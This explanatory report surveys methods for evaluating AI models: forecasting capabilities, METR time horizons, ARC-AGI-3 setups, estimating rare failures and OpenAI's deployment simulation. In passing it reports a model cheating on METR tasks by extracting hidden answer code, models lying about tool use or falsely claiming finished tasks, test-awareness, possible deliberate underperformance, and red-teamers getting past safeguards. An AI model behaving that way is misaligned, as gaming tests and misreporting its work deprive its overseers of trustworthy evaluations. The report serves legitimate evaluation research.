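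This explains how steady progress can look sudden and also suggests a way to forecast some jumps. A developer can measure accuracy per token in smaller models and extend the trend to predict when whole answers will start to be correct. But all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, so for the bank's customers the ability does arrive suddenly.

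Some jumps have causes other than scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence* studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can solve only if it has enough layers, or successive stages of processing. With too few layers, it fails however finely the tester scores it. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that emergence is always an artifact of scoring, but we can't tell from an artificial problem how many of the jumps in real models have a similar cause.

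A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps in performance but not others. One kind of jump remains when researchers train several copies of a model from different random seeds and the copies split into two groups, one much better at the task than the other. If the share of successful copies grows with model size, the average score over many copies rises gradually, but a company that can afford to train its largest model only once will still get a model from one group or the other.

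### Why test scores are harder to forecast than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a smoother score alone does not make results predictable. They tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how closely the result on each question tracked the computing power used in training.

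Researchers first measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with the computing power used in training. When they instead calculated the correct option's share of the probability given to the listed options, only 40% of the questions showed a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and using the Brier score, which changes smoothly, did little to restore it.

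Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and one wrong option 1%, with almost nothing on the others. A larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The correct option's probability has tripled, but its share of the total has fallen from 67% to 43%, so the larger model gets wrong a question the smaller one got right. To forecast the score, a developer therefore has to forecast the wrong options' probabilities too. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, but it requires more than extending the usual loss curve.

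Answering multiple-choice questions is also the task on which a language model most resembles a classifier. The trend was strong when the researchers considered everything the model could write, but weakened when they considered only a short list of labels. Open-ended output therefore can't be the only reason capabilities are hard to forecast.

The models in this study were small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite two results that are more hopeful. Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks than when they looked at single tasks, and Du and colleagues reported that scores become predictable once a model's loss falls below a threshold. A combined score can help a developer decide whether a larger model is worth the money, but it is less useful for predicting whether that model will be able to write working malware.

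### What a fixed benchmark can establish

A benchmark tests every model on the same tasks and scores the answers in the same way, which makes it useful for comparing models and tracking progress. It is a less reliable guide to how a model will perform on tasks outside the benchmark.

Test scores can overstate a model's abilities if it has trained on very similar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a sign of this in Google's Gemini 3. The foundation's earlier benchmarks are puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or saying which colour each number stood for, the model's written reasoning still used the right colours. The foundation believes that leading models have seen so many similar puzzles, by accident or design, that they no longer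 have to solve the test puzzles as new problems. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they closely resemble the public ones.

Even a genuine high score may not mean that a model can do real work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own capabilities index.

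### Trying to bring out more ability

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand to find dangerous abilities or ways past its safeguards. They can follow up a promising answer and try things that no benchmark contains. One confirmed success shows that a problem exists, but the results depend on who takes part. In Gray Swan's competitions, only 26% of participants ever got past a model's safeguards, so five people picked at random from those participants would have had a 22% chance of including nobody who succeeded. Red-teaming also can't measure how often a failure will happen in ordinary use, because the experts choose their inputs to cause it.

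Elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of a model, for example with better prompts, more attempts or useful tools. Better supporting software made GPT-4 Turbo much more successful at exploiting software flaws. Testers can also use a version of the model with fewer restrictions, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company provided both the finished model and a version it called "railfree".

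Another method is fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further on solved examples of the task. This can help when a model refuses the task or answers in the wrong format. But if the score rises, it may be hard to tell whether the training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference matters little if the developer plans to publish the weights, since anyone could then do the same training, but it matters more if the developer controls who can fine-tune the model.

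Elicitation can also make a test too easy if the tester keeps adjusting the setup to suit the test tasks. METR avoids this by choosing and adjusting its software on a small set of development tasks, then running the model on a separate, larger set. Developers of classifiers take the same precaution when they test on held-out data.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR is best known for its "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks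 are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

Unlike most benchmark scores, the time horizon has no maximum, so METR can put models from 2019 and 2026 on one graph and extend the trend. For models released up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 400 hours in a year, compared with 320 hours at the four-month doubling time in METR's original graph.

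The measure is less useful for judging whether a company can rely on a model for a particular task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also reports 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A few faulty tasks could also distort a 99% estimate.

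A time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that the larger task set it introduced in January 2026 slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. It expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

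Strong models eventually run out of difficult tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set. GPT-5.6 Sol then added a grading problem, because METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

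| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A trend is useful for this only while progress stays close to it, so it would not reveal a model that was far above it. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

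The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Using one model to test another

People can only write tests for abilities they have thought of. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) widened the search by having one language model, the "scientist", generate tasks for a second model, which can be a copy of the first. The system grades the answers automatically. Lu and colleagues found thousands of capabilities and some surprising failures in GPT, Claude and Llama models. In surveys, people largely agreed with the automatic grades.

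A search like this might have revealed that a language model could predict reoffending before any user tried it. But a long list of discoveries doesn't show how many abilities the search missed. A scientist model may also fail to think of certain tasks or be unable to judge the answers, and if it is a copy of the model under test, it is likely to have the same blind spots.

METR's November tests suggest that models can't yet take over all the work of designing evaluations. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' results, because designing a full evaluation is harder than inventing a single task. But it means people still have to decide which of the many possible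 tests are worth running.

### Predicting success on a single task

None of these methods lets a user predict whether a model will succeed at the next task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by rating tasks and models on the same scales.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it contains. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, even though none requires more skill, just as a ten-token answer is harder to get right than a single token.

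A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For example, a question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne secretly moves it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate success at each level, they used only questions that demanded no more than that level on every other scale, so that a question wouldn't count as hard reasoning when the real obstacle was obscure knowledge. If a model has an ability of 2 in logical reasoning and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, and the gap in logical reasoning explains why.

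For more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program for each model to predict its success from the 18 ratings and a 19th for how hard the answer was to guess. They used the AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each program ranked successes above failures. The calibration error is the typical gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual success rates.

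| Questions | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It too scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a specialised chip for each model, while training the program that used the ratings took four seconds on an ordinary processor.

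These are good results for a method that needs only 19 numbers per question. But on a new benchmark, the program would put a success and a failure in the wrong order about a quarter of the time, which is too often for a decision where one mistake would have very serious consequences.

On new benchmarks, the forecasts' AUC also fell more for reasoning models (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for other models (by 0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that the benchmarks contained too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, which is far weaker than current models, so the same questions would now be even less informative. The method may also work less well for agents, because few of the questions required a model to act over many steps.

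### The same model at 70% and at 100%

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a result can depend on the setup. The benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the benchmark includes only games that at least two of them could finish.

The score for a level is calculated by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the model uses, then squaring the result, with a cap for models that use fewer actions than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25%. The test stops a model once it has used five times as many, when it could score at most about 4%.

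In March 2026, the best of the four leading models on the official ARC-AGI-3 list scored 0.5%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup uses the same weights but also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

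| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The setup even changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but its 97.7% in ARC Prize's list of results is below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The amount of reasoning a tester allows can also affect the score. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the "low" reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest, and was 35.2% with no reasoning. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting.

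OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% score itself and argued that the official test had put its model at a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard setup and an adapted one. The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapted one is more relevant for judging what someone could do with a model, because it comes closer to what customers can get from it.

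The speed of the improvement also surprised the test's developers, who had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Squaring the ratio makes progress look more abrupt, but it probably doesn't explain the whole jump. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, so a score that only counted finished levels would probably have jumped too.

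### What a failed attempt shows

In early trials of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on two of the games. Researchers then tested it with additional software that a team had developed using other games from the benchmark. Its score rose to 97.1% on one of the two games and stayed at 0% on the other. Because the initial scores were identical, they couldn't be used to predict which game the model would nearly master with the right help.

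This supports Barnett and Thiergart's view that a test sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. A success counts toward that bound only if it is genuine, which is why METR had to decide how to treat GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Failures are better evidence that a model lacks an ability when skilled people have made many serious attempts with good tools, but they can't rule out that an untried method would work or that the model failed on purpose.

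Developers could not have allowed for this in both of Opus 4.6's games with a single safety margin, such as treating a model as dangerous once it comes within 20 points of a worrying score. A developer that relies on a model's inability to do something dangerous needs to repeat the test whenever better tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

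## Can rare failures be estimated from a limited number of tests?

A model may behave well throughout a test and still have failures too rare to show up in it. A popular chatbot answers far more requests in a day than testers can check, so even very rare failures may reach users.

### What a clean test rules out

If a system fails at rate p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test allows at 95% confidence:

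p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and at that rate ten million uses would produce about 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

Even very rare failures matter when a model handles many inputs. If each input has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63% across a million inputs and more than 99.99% across ten million.

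The bound is the same for classifiers and generative models. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies it to a program that flags AI-written text. The program would have to process 2,995 human-written documents without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists use the 3/n rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

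Public safety benchmarks are usually too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests. Such a model would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. Even if a model gave no harmful answers on the largest benchmark in that review, which has 2,100 prompts, its rate of harmful answers could still be 0.14%.

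The bound is too low if the trials are related or the grader misses failures. If the grader catches only half of failures, 1,000 runs without a detected failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%.

### Rare inputs and rare answers

A fixed classifier's rare failures come from rare inputs, but a chatbot that samples its answers can also fail rarely on a common input.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five small open models gave harmful answers to the StrongREJECT requests. At a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

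Small grading errors matter when each request gets so many answers. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the grader made fewer such errors, at least on Olmo's answers.

Other failures depend mostly on the input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. They took a majority vote over several answers to each variant, which removes many of the random errors. In their three main examples, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a problem. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often failed a problem about juggling balls when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

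Such patterns can reduce the number of runs needed to measure rare failures. Plain random sampling takes about ten million runs to measure a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. Kim and colleagues instead sampled the failure-prone variants more often and corrected for this when calculating the failure rate. In the best case, they needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. They could also distinguish two models with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same problem.

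### Forecasting from near misses

A test can provide useful information about failures even if none occur, because some queries come closer to causing one than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries.

One method starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given behaviour when answering that query. Testers can measure this directly by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one specific text, they can instead multiply the model's probabilities for the tokens in that text. This takes little compute and works for extremely small probabilities, but it misses answers that convey the same information in other words.

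The next step turns each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

The logarithms are natural. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the formula spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all look like zero.

The researchers then take the ten highest scores in the test and estimate what share S of all queries would score higher than each. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about one in 1,000 for the top score and ten in 1,000 for the tenth. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that for many kinds of data the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. They fit the line

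log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score Q that only one query in n exceeds. Its share is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b.

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula in the paper has a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives it with a plus sign. The last step turns the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

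Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives a line with a = −5.76 and b = −19.57. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the forecast score by 0.4:

| Number of queries (n) | Forecast highest score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.24% |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |

No query in the test came close to failing regularly, but the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that would fail about once in 60 attempts. With the misprinted sign, that forecast failure rate would be over 99%.

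### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information, with 100,000 queries for each written by another language model. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and for the same models before post-training. For comparison, they also forecast it by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the test.

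The average log error, in powers of ten, was 1.7 for the straight-line method (a factor of about 50) and 2.4 for the bell curve (a factor of about 250). The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points in every setting, so many of these errors involved tiny probabilities.

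Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the straight-line method's average log error from 2.0 to 1.3, but hardly improved the bell-curve method. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. Their forecasts had an average log error of 1.3, compared with 2.5 for forecasts using the bell curve.

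Most of these tests used the probability that a model would produce one specific text. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a keyword. In three quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

### What can make the forecast wrong

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. They suggest collecting test queries from past use or a small trial release, but they didn't test what happens when the distribution changes. They also assume that users don't adapt. A user who revises each request based on the last refusal will send queries from a different distribution, and their success rate may rise much faster than the line predicts.

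Even with the same source, the test may miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that makes a model much more likely to fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, but a million queries in use would contain about 100. If the test contained none, the line would describe only the ordinary queries, and the forecast could be far too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum used real toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' queries may have been more alike than real requests are, because all the queries for each topic came from one language model following one set of instructions.

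Schwarzer and Niekum also explain mathematically why the forecast can be too high or too low. Chance variation among the highest test scores usually makes it too high, while omitting a kind of query from the tests makes it too low. If the true scores curve away from the line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

The researchers propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. However, a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In one setting, the score measured only whether the model revealed a password in the first token of its reply, so the researchers also checked longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 replies, and the trained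 model leaked it in none.

The forecast also depends heavily on the grader, because only the ten highest scores are used to make it. In the keyword experiment, a refusal that mentioned the keyword would count as a failure, while correct instructions that avoided it would not. If a few such mistakes produce the highest scores, the line predicts how often the grader makes errors rather than how often the model fails.

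### Making failures common enough to count

Testers can estimate how often a particular rare failure happens by making it more common, counting it, and working back to the original rate. Importance sampling does this by drawing from a different distribution and weighting each result. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 runs, and a less safe version gives it once in ten. The less safe version gives the answer 10,000 times as often, so the tester counts each occurrence as 0.0001 of a failure. If 1,000 runs of that version produce 100 such answers, they add up to 0.01 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in 100,000.

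Angell and colleagues used this method with less safe versions of their five models. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed a model's token probabilities with those of a less safe version in different proportions. They measured how often the mixtures complied with harmful requests and extended the trend to the original model. This method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to identify the requests that the original model would occasionally comply with.

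*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that requires grading answers from only one altered model. In one example, a model trained to write code that compares passwords securely wrote insecure code so rarely that 2,000 runs typically contained no failures. The researchers reversed and exaggerated the training's effect on the token probabilities until 124 of 1,024 runs failed. They then used the token probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate would fall if they gradually undid this change.

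Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rates. About 1,000 graded runs were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. However, the method requires two versions of the model and all their token probabilities, which outside testers usually can't get for a commercial chatbot.

All these methods can miss failures that the altered model doesn't share. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gave the example of a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 runs and a "numbskull" once in a million. If the altered, less safe version says only "numbskull", the trend will give an estimate of one insult in a million, about a tenth of the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this "under-coverage". Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*,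 sample from the original model instead of an altered one, repeatedly shifting effort towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Importance sampling can't give a useful estimate if the search finds no failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find any. The researchers used tiny language models with one to four layers and estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. The researchers ran it 4.3 billion times to find the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

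The alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the numbers the model computes just before it scores the tokens. One version splits these numbers into two parts for each input and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine each first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real cases into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial cases that produce the chosen token.

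Importance sampling was more accurate overall than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation because it might work when inputs that cause failures are too hard to find. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that such methods could account for catastrophic behaviour that a search would miss.

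In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so estimated zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate, because the two parts aren't really independent.

They proposed a method based on splitting, which researchers had already used on image classifiers. Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one case in ten gets partway to a failure, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six steps, the failure rate is one in a million. At each step, the method discards the cases that fall short and generates new ones from the rest. The method was often more accurate than activation extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were counted as equally bad. When underestimates were counted as much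 worse, activation extrapolation could do better because it tended to overestimate.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting on full answers from large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They needed only the models' replies, as few as 200, to estimate how often a model would write extremely long answers. But they generated the prompts artificially, and using a different source of prompts changed the results substantially. They warn that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

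Real conversations are a better source of prompts, but AlgeriaTech reports that replaying them with a new model, as in OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Estimating rarer failures requires extrapolation, which is hard to check. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates because their models were small enough to run billions of times. Jones and colleagues used much larger models and tested forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they started with. Nobody has shown that such a forecast holds when extended from a few thousand test queries to the billions that a popular chatbot receives.

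## Does a model behave in use as it does in tests?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to estimate how often it will misbehave in use, mainly from how often it misbehaves in tests. The two rates can differ because real users send inputs unlike those in the tests, or because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

Classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar inputs, as the eye-disease classifier did with the new type of camera. But an ordinary classifier can't recognize that it is being tested, because its calculation doesn't deal with who is asking or what will follow from the answer. It may do better on test pictures because they look different from the ones in use, but a tester can fix that by taking the test pictures from the clinic that will use the program. A language model's training data includes text about AI testing. The model can infer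 from small details that a request looks like an exam, and then reason about what the examiner wants. A test of a language model therefore has to resemble real use and also contain no details that reveal it is a test.

A model might behave better in a test than in use in order to pass, or it might do something reckless because it takes the scenario for a game. All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in the tests, so a gap doesn't always mean that the test made the model look better than it is.

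### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tries to reduce both problems by testing models on real conversations, a method called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply.

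An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before. For each kind already recorded, a language model with fixed instructions grades every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast rate for the new model. The researchers freeze these forecasts before the release, then run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Testers who sample real requests don't have to guess what people will ask, which was the main difficulty with open-ended inputs. A larger sample will cover more of what people ask, as long as they keep asking similar things.

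The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harmful content, such as hate speech or help with violence, and dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, its coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results apply to ordinary ChatGPT use.

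Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts tested whether the method can predict behavior in advance. They registered a first set of these on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

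### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every version, and any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the actual rates. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given 0.87.

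Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test of the method. OpenAI's usual safety test for release decisions uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts are so unusual that they are a poor guide to everyday rates. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the ones about hate, but only 0.039% of its replies in everyday use were hateful.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven, about as many as expected by chance. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no version failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

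But a developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

The simulation also did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 but no better on average (p = 0.66). If the method had no real advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two thirds of the time. The average gives most weight to common behaviours, and a few of them determined the result. The table gives four examples, in cases per 100,000 replies.

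| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation was much less accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted that this behaviour would become much rarer, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

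The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is partly because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. The method is useful for warning that a behaviour's rate may be about to change, but a developer can't yet treat each forecast as a measurement.

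The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than the hard prompts do is also modest. The researchers converted the hard prompts' results into everyday rates using a line fitted to only three earlier models. The simulation did better on six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they don't present the result as confirmed. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts registered before the release.

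### Was it the simulation or the users?

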